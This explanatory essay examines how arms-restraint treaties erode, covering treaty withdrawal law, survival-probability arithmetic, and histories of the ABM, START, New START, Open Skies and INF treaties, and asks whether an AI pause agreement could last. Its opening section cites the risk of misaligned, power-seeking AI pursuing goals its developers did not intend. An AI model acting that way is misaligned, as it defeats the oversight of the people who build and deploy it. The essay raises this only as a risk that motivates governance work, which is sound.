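# How quickly international restraint agreements fail, and whether one on AI could last

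## What it means for an agreement to have a failure rate

States sometimes agree not to build, test or use a technology they judge too dangerous. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. States later signed treaties to limit missile defences, ban biological and chemical weapons, and keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Some of these treaties are still in force, and others have ended. Researchers now propose a similar agreement for advanced AI. Whether it would be worth having depends a good deal on how long it would last.

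The danger here is misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains why the number of potential developers matters. Once some actors can build very capable systems, more will gain the ability over time unless someone works to prevent it. They will differ in caution, appetite for risk and how much they stand to gain. Each decision to deploy may add so little risk that it looks reasonable to the actor making it, but the small risks accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that ten actors each run an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a catastrophic deployment. Together they run a chance of about 1 percent a year, or about 39 percent over fifty years.

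Carlsmith grants that extra developers add little danger if alignment turns out to be easy, and that industries such as pharmaceuticals have competed hard without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation and liability prevented one. But where safety depends on every developer's caution, an agreement has to cover all of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that a US-Chinese pact without global enforcement would hold off the next competitor for perhaps a couple of years. The agreement also has to last. One that fails in its thirtieth year has postponed the danger by thirty years, which may be very valuable, but the yearly risk then starts to add up again.

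### Four ways to fail

A restraint regime is a treaty, moratorium or settled practice by which states hold back from building, testing or using something, along with any bodies that monitor it. Its erosion hazard is the chance per year that a regime still working at the start of the year stops restraining states. Whether a regime has failed depends on how states behave, so it survives the expiry of its treaty if every party goes on holding back. It fails if a party secretly builds the forbidden weapon, even while the treaty remains in force.

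Withdrawal, a party's formal exit under the agreement's own terms or general treaty law, is the easiest failure to see. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, according to the legal note *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*. A lapse, in which an agreement reaches its end date and nobody renews or replaces it, is less noticeable. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, lapsed in 2026 after the one five-year extension its text allowed.

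Treaty registers don't record secret defections. None of the 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has ever withdrawn, but Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted that his country had violated it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) includes this case in its treaty survey. Counting only formal exits would make the convention look like a complete success.

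The remaining kind of failure is hollowing out, in which the text stays in force but the parties stop carrying it out. Russia suspended its participation in New START three years before the treaty ended. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, governments were due to submit new emissions plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had done so by September, according to Finke. Hollowing out is the hardest kind of failure to assign a date to, because it seldom happens on a particular day. Two careful historians could put the end of the same regime years apart, which makes any estimate of a yearly failure rate uncertain too.

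A change in treaty design can also turn one kind of failure into another. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) treats exit clauses as insurance. A government that knows it can leave is readier to join and to accept deep commitments, and if the agreement stops serving its interests, it is more likely to leave openly than to stay and cheat. Removing the exit clause therefore might not lower the erosion hazard, and may only shift failures from withdrawal to secret defection, which the other parties discover later. Helfer gives equal weight to the danger of making exit too easy. Governments will then leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this will invest less in complying themselves.

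### The law of leaving a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets the general rules for withdrawal. Under Article 54, a party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Withdrawal ends a two-party treaty, while a treaty with many parties normally continues among those that remain. If an AI agreement depended on the United States and China, though, its legal survival might matter little once either had left.

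Article 56 covers treaties with no provision on ending or exit. Helfer cites a study of 142 agreements in which more than half of the security agreements had no exit clause. A party to such a treaty may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. The test is vague because the drafters could not agree on a sharper one. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, reporting to the UN's International Law Commission, included disarmament treaties in a list of those that should continue indefinitely, but the proposal divided the commission and the list was dropped. If an AI agreement had no exit clause, its parties could expect to argue about whether they had a right to withdraw.

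Article 62 deals with a fundamental change of circumstances and sets strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. Finke suggests this might arise with AI if a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced systems than the members have. But negotiators would almost certainly have discussed that danger, which would make it hard to call unforeseen. Governments still try to use Article 62 despite these conditions. Russia relied partly on it when it suspended New START, which provided for withdrawal but not for suspension, and the United States called the step illegal.

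Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also lets each party suspend a treaty as far as it is itself concerned if another party's material breach radically changes the position of every other party. A breach of limits on a decisive technology fits that description well, so a single proven violation could lawfully release every other party.

Arms control negotiators usually prefer to write an exit clause into the treaty, and most have copied the same one. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) traces it to the talks on the 1963 test ban. The American and British draft listed specific grounds for leaving, including a violation by another party and nuclear explosions by a state outside the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a general right based on national sovereignty, and he wanted to avoid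 any hint that the parties had China in mind. The two sides settled on what is now called the "supreme interests" clause, which lets a party leave once it concludes that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests.

This clause often appears beside a statement that the treaty has unlimited duration. The test ban text in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, states that the treaty is of unlimited duration and in the next sentence grants the right to leave. Article XV of the ABM Treaty, as quoted by the US Department of Justice (2009), contains the same two provisions. "Unlimited duration" in an arms treaty thus means that the treaty has no end date, not that its members have promised to stay.

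In practice the departing state judges for itself whether events meet the standard. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, a student note in a law journal, accepts this but argues that the state must decide in good faith. The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty tried to add an outside check by requiring the departing party to send the UN Security Council a statement of the events that led it to leave. The only serious test of this check has been North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 1993, drew back, and left in 2003. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the 2003 withdrawal as the first use of such a clause in a modern multilateral arms control agreement. Bunn and Timerbaev think North Korea's reasons were plainly inadequate. The Security Council, facing a likely Chinese veto, took no action to keep North Korea in the treaty.

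Notice periods give the other parties time to react to a withdrawal. According to Helfer, they are most often six or twelve months, but they tend to be shorter in arms control. The test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention require three months, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days in the text published by the US Department of State. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) reports a six-month period for that treaty, which covers observation flights. For AI, Finke recommends four months, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken so far to build a frontier data centre. On that reasoning, the notice period depends on the speed of breakout, a rapid move from compliance to the forbidden capability before others can respond, and the right figure would shrink if construction became faster.

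### The arithmetic of a constant rate

Let *h* be the erosion hazard, and suppose for the moment that it never changes. A regime survives its first year with probability 1 − *h*, its second with the same probability again, and so on, so the chance that it is still working after *t* years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

| Yearly erosion hazard | Working after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
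| 1 percent | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 2 percent | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 5 percent | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |

If each agreement had a 2 percent chance of failing every year, half of them would be gone after about 34 years, though a rate that low would go unnoticed in any single year. The 2 percent figure is an assumption used for illustration, and the actual rate has to be estimated from the historical record.

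When the failure rate varies from year to year, the chance of survival can be estimated from the cumulative hazard, *H*, which is the sum of the yearly rates up to a given date. For small rates, the chance of survival is close to e^(−H). The sum is not itself a probability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year. The chance that the event has happened by then is about 11 percent, because something that has already failed cannot fail again.

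If the yearly failure rate is constant, however small, its sum over the years grows without limit and the chance that the agreement survives falls towards zero. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, a paper on what anything would need to last indefinitely, puts the chance of surviving forever under a constant yearly risk at exactly zero. An agreement meant to be permanent but with a constant failure rate therefore only postpones what it prohibits, possibly for a long time.

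### Two ways out

The first way an agreement can avoid certain eventual failure is for its failure rate to fall quickly enough. It has a chance of never failing if and only if the cumulative hazard, which is the failure rate added up over time, stays finite over unlimited time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state this condition for the survival of civilization in *Existential Risk and Growth*, and the same mathematics applies to a treaty. Statisticians call the chance of never failing the "cure fraction". *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of research on extreme human lifespans, uses the term for the share of cases in which the event never happens.

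If a regime's failure rate starts at 2 percent a year and declines smoothly, halving every ten years, the total hazard over all future time is 0.02 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.29. The chance that the regime never fails is therefore e^(−0.29), or about 75 percent. Eubanks also expresses this result in "years at risk". An endless future with this falling rate carries about as much danger as 15 years at the starting rate. Most of the danger comes early, so such a regime would deserve much more confidence after thirty years than when it was new.

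An agreement can be certain to fail eventually even if its failure rate falls toward zero. Suppose the rate each year is 2 percent divided by the number of years since the agreement began, counting the first year as one, so that it is 2 percent in the first year and 1 percent in the second. The sum of these rates grows without limit, which makes eventual failure certain, but the agreement would still have about an 86 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. For policy, the hazard accumulated by a given date matters more than whether failure is eventually certain.

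A more practical worry is that the failure rate may never fall below some constant level. Eubanks shows that if any constant chance of total loss remains, the chance of long-run survival falls to zero, whatever happens to the other risks. For an AI agreement, the possibility of war between the main parties might be such a constant risk. Adding a constant risk of 0.2 percent a year to the halving example gives a chance of survival of about 61 percent after a century and 28 percent after five centuries.

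The failure rate may not fall at all. It would fall if the regime were self-entrenching, meaning that its own operation made it harder to leave or overturn over time. Gan's model implies the opposite, because compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI) keeps growing during a pause. A party that cheated later in the pause could therefore reach the frontier faster than one that cheated earlier, and the others would have less time to respond.

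The second escape does not require the regime to last forever. An off-ramp is a development that makes the restraint unnecessary, such as a reliable way to align advanced systems. If the off-ramp arrives at a constant yearly rate *r* and the regime erodes at a constant yearly rate *e*, the two are in a race, and the off-ramp comes first with probability

r / (r + e)

This is because, whenever the first event occurs, the chance that it is the off-ramp equals the off-ramp's share of the combined rate, which never changes. With *r* at 5 percent a year and *e* at 2 percent, the result is 5/7, or about 71 percent, and the average wait until one of them happens is about 14 years.

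The chance depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Either halving the erosion hazard to 1 percent or doubling the off-ramp rate to 10 percent raises the chance to 83 percent, so a year of diplomacy and a year of alignment research can in principle improve it equally. They can also work against each other. If a very strict ban cut erosion to 1 percent but slowed safety research so much that *r* fell to 2 percent, the chance would be 67 percent, slightly lower than before the ban was tightened.

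The formula makes the strong assumption that the two rates are constant and independent. It also counts the chance that the off-ramp comes early, which raises the result. If alignment took exactly twenty years, the regime would have to survive all twenty, and with a 2 percent chance of failure each year it would do so about 67 percent of the time. The remainder in either case is the chance that restraint ends while advanced AI is still dangerous. This is different from the chance of catastrophe, which also depends on what developers do after restraint ends.

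### Rival answers and the available evidence

Writers give four main answers to whether an AI agreement could last. The first is that no such agreement will hold. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the large and growing number of developers makes AI harder to coordinate than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The second is that an agreement only needs to hold for long enough. The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes this view and includes a five-year pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also take it in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, where they answer "no" and call for an off-ramp. Others hope to make the agreement enforce itself, for instance by giving each party the means to halt the others' AI infrastructure. Finally, some fear that an agreement might last too long. Finke points out that interested parties could work to keep the limits in place after safe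 development had become possible.

The evidence bearing on these answers includes case histories of nuclear agreements, large datasets of treaties and international organizations, comparisons of agreements that lasted with ones that did not, formal models, the short record of restraints on AI, and the texts of proposed AI agreements. None of it comes from controlled experiments, because nobody can assign rival powers at random to sign a treaty or go without one. Governments also tend to sign agreements they already expect to keep, so a treaty's long life doesn't by itself show whether it held its parties back or only required them to give up something they never much wanted.

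## Case history: the end of limits on US and Russian strategic weapons

Between 1972 and 2010 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed agreements on strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers with which each could destroy the other. Some limited the weapons and one limited defences against them. None of those limits is legally in force today. *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress, covers most of the history.

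| Agreement | Signed | Took effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | 1972 | Five-year term ran out in 1977; both sides agreed to keep observing it |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | 1972 | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II | 1979 | Never | President Carter pulled it from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| START I | 1991 | 1994 | Expired in December 2009 |
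| Open Skies | 1992 | 2002 | United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
| START II | 1993 | Never | Russia abandoned it in 2002 |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | 2003 | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START | 2010 | 2011 | Expired in February 2026 |

### The ABM Treaty and mutual vulnerability

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first two agreements together in May 1972. The interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers, leaving the United States with 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union with 1,618. The ABM Treaty limited interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming warheads. Each country could defend two sites with up to 100 interceptor launchers at each, and in 1974 they cut this to one site. Neither could build a defence of its whole territory, and neither could test or deploy interceptors at sea, in the air or in space. The treaty did not restrict defences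 against aircraft or shorter-range missiles.

The two sides left their populations exposed on purpose, reasoning that if each could always retaliate after an attack, neither would gain by striking first. A national missile shield would weaken that assurance, because its owner might hope to destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and intercept the rest. The enemy, expecting this, would build more missiles or feel pressure to fire early in a crisis. Limiting defences therefore made it safer for both sides to accept limits on offensive weapons.

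At first, the United States gave up little by complying with the treaty. It opened its one permitted missile-defence site in North Dakota in 1974 and soon closed it as a poor use of money. The forgone benefit of complying looked larger after 1983, when President Reagan began a programme to defend the whole country against a massive Soviet attack. In 1985 American negotiators proposed replacing the treaty with one that allowed wider defences, and the Soviet Union refused. The treaty lasted another sixteen years despite American doubts. In 1998 North Korea tested a three-stage missile, and a commission set up by Congress warned that such weapons were spreading. President Clinton considered a limited national defence, but in September 2000, after disappointing tests, he declined to start building it.

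George W. Bush took office in 2001 determined to build a national missile defense. His officials called the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a relic of the Cold War. They said the country needed protection against small missile attacks from other states and that the treaty blocked the necessary testing. They first asked Russia to join them in setting it aside. Russia thought the Americans were exaggerating the threat from smaller states, and worried that a limited system could later grow into one able to stop many Russian missiles. It offered to discuss amendments, but reportedly wanted a say over which tests were allowed. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and it took effect on 13 June 2002.

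Russia responded by abandoning START II. The treaty would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles with several warheads, which are the most threatening weapons in a first strike and the most attractive targets for one. The US Senate had approved it by 87 votes to 4 in 1996. The Russian parliament delayed, partly in protest at American air strikes on Iraq and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and in 2000 approved it only on conditions tied to the ABM Treaty. When Russia abandoned START II, it had gone nine years without taking effect, and the Congressional Research Service calls the exit largely symbolic.

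People still disagree about how much harm the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty did. The Soviet Union had said that a US exit would be grounds for leaving START I. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) notes that Russia stayed in START I after the US exit and negotiated another treaty. Russia signed this agreement, the Moscow Treaty, within six months of Bush's notice, and it limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads. On this evidence, the predicted collapse did not happen.

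The evidence that the withdrawal did greater harm comes from later events. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that Russia built several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and that President Putin has said they are meant to counter American missile defences. Russia also refused to discuss deeper cuts in offensive weapons unless the United States limited its defences. Putin's explanation is weak evidence by itself, since a government building new weapons has good reason to blame its rival. The refusal to negotiate is stronger evidence, because Russia kept it up for years. The withdrawal probably did little damage to the treaties already in force but made them harder to replace.

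### START I and its replacement

START I was the first of these treaties to require large cuts. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, though its counting rules left out some bomber weapons. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after the signing, and about 30 percent of the weapons that START I covered were left in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. All three joined the treaty and gave up the weapons on their soil, and the United States and Russia finished their cuts on schedule in December 2001. START I took more than three years after the signing to enter into force, but it survived the loss of one of its two original parties.

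From 2006, Russia wanted to replace START I with a new treaty that had similar inspections, while the Bush administration thought much of the detail unnecessary between countries that were no longer enemies. The Obama administration chose to negotiate a full replacement but did not finish before START I expired in December 2009. New START took effect fourteen months later. In the meantime, the Moscow Treaty remained in force but had no verification system of its own.

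### Open Skies

The Open Skies treaty let its members, 34 of them by 2020, fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory to photograph military activity. It did not limit weapons. Each country had to accept a yearly quota of flights, which was 42 for the United States. A team from the country being photographed flew on board, both sides received the pictures, and any other member could buy a copy. The cameras could tell a tank from a truck but probably not one type of tank from another. The United States and Russia already had better satellites, so the treaty mainly helped countries without them, including Russia's neighbours. Members flew more than 1,500 missions.

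Most of the disputes were about access. Russia limited flights over its Kaliningrad region to 500 kilometres, citing disruption to civilian air traffic. It also restricted flights near two breakaway parts of Georgia that it recognized as independent states. The United States retaliated in 2017 by limiting flights over Hawaii and barring Russian crews from staying overnight at two air bases. No American flights took place over Russia in 2018, but they resumed the next year.

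When the Trump administration announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, it cited Russian non-compliance and said Russia might be using the treaty's observation flights to choose infrastructure targets. The Congressional Research Service points out that officials did not explain what the flights added to Russia's own satellite images. The US exit took effect that November, after Trump had lost the election. Russia announced in early 2021 that it would follow, and left that December. The Biden administration did not rejoin. A president can withdraw from a treaty without a Senate vote, but rejoining one normally takes 67 votes in the Senate, so changes of government can end treaties more easily than they can restore them.

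### New START and its suspension

New START set three limits for each side:

- 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each heavy bomber as one warhead however many it could carry
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not

The last limit guarded against a sudden build-up, since a country with many spare launchers could quickly fill them. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. In ten of them, inspectors went to an operating base, picked a missile and counted the warheads on it. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design but had to leave their number visible. Every missile carried a unique identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before new solid-fuelled missiles left its main factory.

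The treaty nearly ended in February 2021. Late in 2020 the first Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted a freeze on all warheads and new verification measures, but Russia rejected the offer. President Biden, two weeks into his term, agreed with Putin to extend the treaty by five years, the most its text allowed. They completed the extension two days before the treaty would have expired.

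A year later Russia invaded Ukraine, and on 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. He cited Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia, and the nuclear forces of Britain and France, which the treaty did not count. Russia stopped exchanging data and refused inspections and consultative meetings. Both sides had paused inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits and notify the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States rejected the suspension as legally invalid and withheld its own data in return. In September 2023 it proposed talks on compliance and on what should follow the treaty, and Russia declined in December.

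The limits held up better than the inspections. According to *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the expiry, the US State Department saw no large-scale Russian activity above the limits after the suspension, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Without inspections, American analysts had to rely on satellites and other remote intelligence, and could no longer tell full compliance from a minor breach.

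Observers drew opposite lessons from this record. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) argues that Russia was using the treaty as leverage over Ukraine and had not rejected arms control, since it never invoked the withdrawal clause. Weaver (2026), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, counts at least nine arms control agreements that Russia has violated under Putin. People who stress these violations put little trust in a promise to respect limits without inspections. Both readings fit Russia's conduct, so a government's choice between them depended a good deal on what it already believed about Russia.

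### The expiry and the argument about China

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's main limits, without verification, for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes a last attempt in Abu Dhabi, where the two sides reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. A Russian spokesman confirmed those discussions, but American officials did not. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump wrote that day that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension.

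The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, gave the American reasons in Geneva. New START did not cover some of Russia's new long-range systems or its shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which it has many more than the United States, and it placed no limit on China. The US Defense Department estimated in 2024 that China might have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. If the United States must deter Russia and China at once, parity with Russia alone may leave it with too few weapons. In a statement quoted in a National Institute for Public Policy paper (2026), the United States called the treaty's limits "no longer relevant" for this reason.

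This view predates Trump. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress warned of a "two-nuclear-peer" threat and recommended deciding what forces the country needed before negotiating new limits. In June 2024 a senior Biden official said the United States might have to deploy more warheads in the coming years if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing. So although Trump let the treaty lapse, a different president might also have been reluctant to sign a long-term replacement that left China out.

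Critics accept that China is expanding its arsenal but deny that the United States needs more weapons in response. Daryl Kimball argues in the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) that more than 1,550 deliverable warheads are already enough to deter all adversaries, and that adding to them would prompt Russia and China to do the same. China refuses to join talks on reductions because its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, which it says should cut first. Russia wants Britain and France included if China is.

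The argument about China is a better explanation for refusing a long treaty than for not answering the offer of a one-year freeze. Adding warheads to American land-based and submarine missiles would take many months, and in some cases years, so a short freeze would have caused little delay. Trump also said in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia without China. The lack of verification is a stronger objection to Putin's offer, although the United States could have responded by asking for inspections.

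### What has happened since February 2026

Both countries could expand their deployed arsenals quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could put 400 to 500 more warheads on its submarines within many months, and eventually double the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800. It could load stored weapons onto its bombers in days or weeks. Russia could add roughly 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If each side used all its spare capacity, both deployed arsenals could nearly double. New START had limited the weapons each side deployed but not the warheads it held in reserve. An AI pause that stopped training but left the chips in place would create a similar overhang of unused capacity, available when the pause ended.

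So far neither side seems to have used that reserve. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Washington has made no such promise and denies that any informal agreement exists. In late September, DeCamp (2026) wrote in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that there was no sign of extra warheads or launchers on either side. This is a journalist's observation, not an official count, and the two governments no longer exchange the data needed to check it. The United States has also taken a step towards expansion with a 2025 law that set aside $62 million for work, starting after 1 March 2026, on reopening submarine launch tubes it had closed to comply with New START.

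*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant published six months after the expiry, found no arms control dialogue under way. In September a Kremlin spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long. That month Russia's envoy in Geneva warned that American plans to put weapons in orbit endangered any talks on a successor treaty (Fenin, *Атомный разрыв*, 2026). Russia was again objecting to space weapons, more than two decades after the ABM Treaty's ban on interceptors in space had ended.

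On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the declaration gave no timetable and mentioned no negotiations on reducing arsenals. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports a possible change in China's position, because Xi's statement before the meeting left out the usual demand that the US and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. But Trump said that morning that China had asked the US to cut 2,000 weapons in return for China stopping its build-up, and that this would be hard for him.

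If a restraint regime lasts as long as states hold back, the US-Russian one may still be in effect ten months after its treaty ended. But either government could now abandon restraint more easily, because it would not have to give notice or break a legal promise. Loading more missiles also takes time, so ten months without visible growth is only modest evidence that the restraint will last.

### Which causes ended which limits

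New technology mattered most to the ABM Treaty, though the hope of a working defence mattered more than any existing weapon. The Bush administration declared its first interceptors in Alaska operational only in late 2004, more than two years after leaving the treaty, and doubts about how well they worked persisted for years. The missile programmes of states outside the treaty, such as North Korea, also contributed, because they were the main argument for a defence. An agreement can therefore come under strain once one party believes a valuable technology is within reach, even if that party is wrong about how well it will work.

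Changes of government decided the timing. Clinton and Bush faced much the same ABM Treaty and similar missile threats, but only Bush withdrew. Biden extended New START within weeks of taking office, after Trump had let it come close to expiring. Many governments will come to power during an agreement that has to last for decades, and a single one that is hostile to it at the wrong moment can end it.

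Wars weakened these limits mainly by stopping negotiations. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the chance of ratifying SALT II. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended talks on what should follow New START, and the dispute over Western support for Ukraine led Russia to suspend its participation in the treaty. During the Cold War, the two governments often kept nuclear arms talks separate from their other disputes. Russia now openly rejects that separation, and China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan. An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably face the same pressure, since Taiwan would still be in dispute.

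China's build-up changed what the United States wanted from a treaty with Russia. No Russian concession could fully address US concerns about China, because Russia cannot limit Chinese weapons. A rising power outside a treaty is therefore harder to deal with than a dispute between the parties, unless that power can be brought in or the limits can be adjusted as it grows.

New START's end date made all of these problems worse, because a treaty with a fixed term ends if the parties fail to act. The treaty allowed only one extension, so after the 2021 extension it was certain to end in 2026 unless the parties agreed on something new. War blocked a replacement for most of that time, and by the end the United States no longer wanted the old limits. The ABM Treaty had no end date. It lasted through sixteen years of American efforts to loosen or replace it because ending it required a decision to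 withdraw, which no president before George W. Bush was willing to make.

### What this record can and cannot show

The eight agreements involve the same two powers, and the fate of one often determined the fate of the next. Russia dropped START II because the United States had left the ABM Treaty. One American president left both the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies Treaty, and later let New START expire. Counting each of these as an independent failure would exaggerate how much we can learn from the record about treaties in general. Some agreements ended when new ones replaced them, and any estimate of the yearly failure rate depends on whether those endings count as failures.

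The record is better evidence of what is possible. Two hostile powers accepted inspectors at their missile bases, and they stayed close to the agreed numbers for the three years between Russia's suspension of New START and the treaty's expiry. Restraint has also continued without a legal cap. No treaty cap on strategic weapons was legally in force between the end of the interim agreement in 1977 and the start of START I in 1994, although the Federation of American Scientists describes 2026 as the first time since 1972 without one. In 1977 the two sides agreed to keep observing the old launcher limits, but these did not stop them from putting more warheads on each missile.

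This history doesn't establish how an AI agreement would fare under similar strain. A country that falls a few hundred warheads behind can still destroy its attacker, so the United States and Russia could tolerate small breaches and leave an offer unanswered for months. If a short lead in AI could give one side a decisive advantage, waiting would be much riskier for governments.

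## Case history: the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles

The strategic arms treaties ended openly, through withdrawal, replacement or expiry. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 ended after the United States caught Russia building a missile that the treaty banned. By then China, which had never joined, had a large force of intermediate-range missiles. President Trump cited both Russia's breach and China's missiles as reasons for leaving. It matters which counted for more, because better inspections might deter a breach but would not constrain a country outside the treaty.

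### What the treaty banned

The treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing, producing or flight-testing nuclear or conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft stayed legal. The ban had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice under the usual clause allowing withdrawal if a country decided its supreme interests were in jeopardy.

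The negotiations began over the SS-20, a three-warhead Soviet missile that could reach most of NATO's European members but not the United States. European governments feared that an American president would not risk losing New York to defend Bonn. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in five European countries while offering to negotiate. Nearly 3 million people protested across Europe in October 1983, and the Soviet Union left the talks when the first American missiles arrived later that year. The talks resumed in 1985, and in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the complete ban that Ronald Reagan had proposed in 1981.

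The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), though the Service's treaty catalogue puts the Soviet total at about 1,750. No earlier treaty had abolished a category of weapon that both sides had already deployed and thought vital. But both countries gave up less than these totals suggest. Frank Carlucci, then US defense secretary, told the Senate in 1988 that they could still aim longer-range missiles at the same targets.

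Earlier treaties had relied almost entirely on satellites for verification. Under the 1987 treaty, inspectors visited storage sites, missile bases and the places where each side destroyed its missiles. They could make up to 20 short-notice inspections and kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country, but they could go only to sites listed in the treaty. The inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides had finished destroying their missiles. The ban was permanent, so from then on each side had to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was complying.

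### How Russia disguised the missile

A cruise missile can turn in flight and land with fuel left, so the treaty defined its range as the farthest it could fly before running out of fuel. This range is hard for outside observers to measure because a single test shows them only how far the missile flew. The treaty also let both sides test naval and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land, even at ranges forbidden to ground-launched missiles.

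Russia combined these rules, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 statement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Russia first flew the missile, the 9M729, from a fixed launcher to a distance well over 500 kilometres, as if it were meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile from a mobile launcher to a distance under 500 kilometres. Either test could pass as legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

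The tests began in 2008. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, said analysts had known about a new cruise missile from the start but took years to establish that it was ground-launched. Some senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet to protect New START while the Senate was debating it. Gottemoeller's explanation fits the method Coats later described, but it doesn't rule out the senators' suspicion.

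### Accusations, talks and exit

The 2014 finding did not name the missile or present evidence. Russia denied any violation, complained about the lack of evidence and pressed three accusations of its own.

| What Russia objected to | Russia's argument | The American reply |
|---|---|---|
| Target missiles used to test missile defences | They fly to forbidden ranges | They have never carried warheads, and the treaty allows old rocket stages for research |
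| Armed drones | They fit the treaty's definition of a cruise missile | They return to base like aircraft |
| Mk-41 launchers at missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland | The Navy fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from the same launcher | The land version lacks the software and equipment to do so |

Russia's complaint about launchers was the hardest to answer. Earlier arms control agreements had required similar systems with different purposes to differ in ways the other side could observe. The INF Treaty had no such rule, so the United States was asking Russia to trust its assurance about software.

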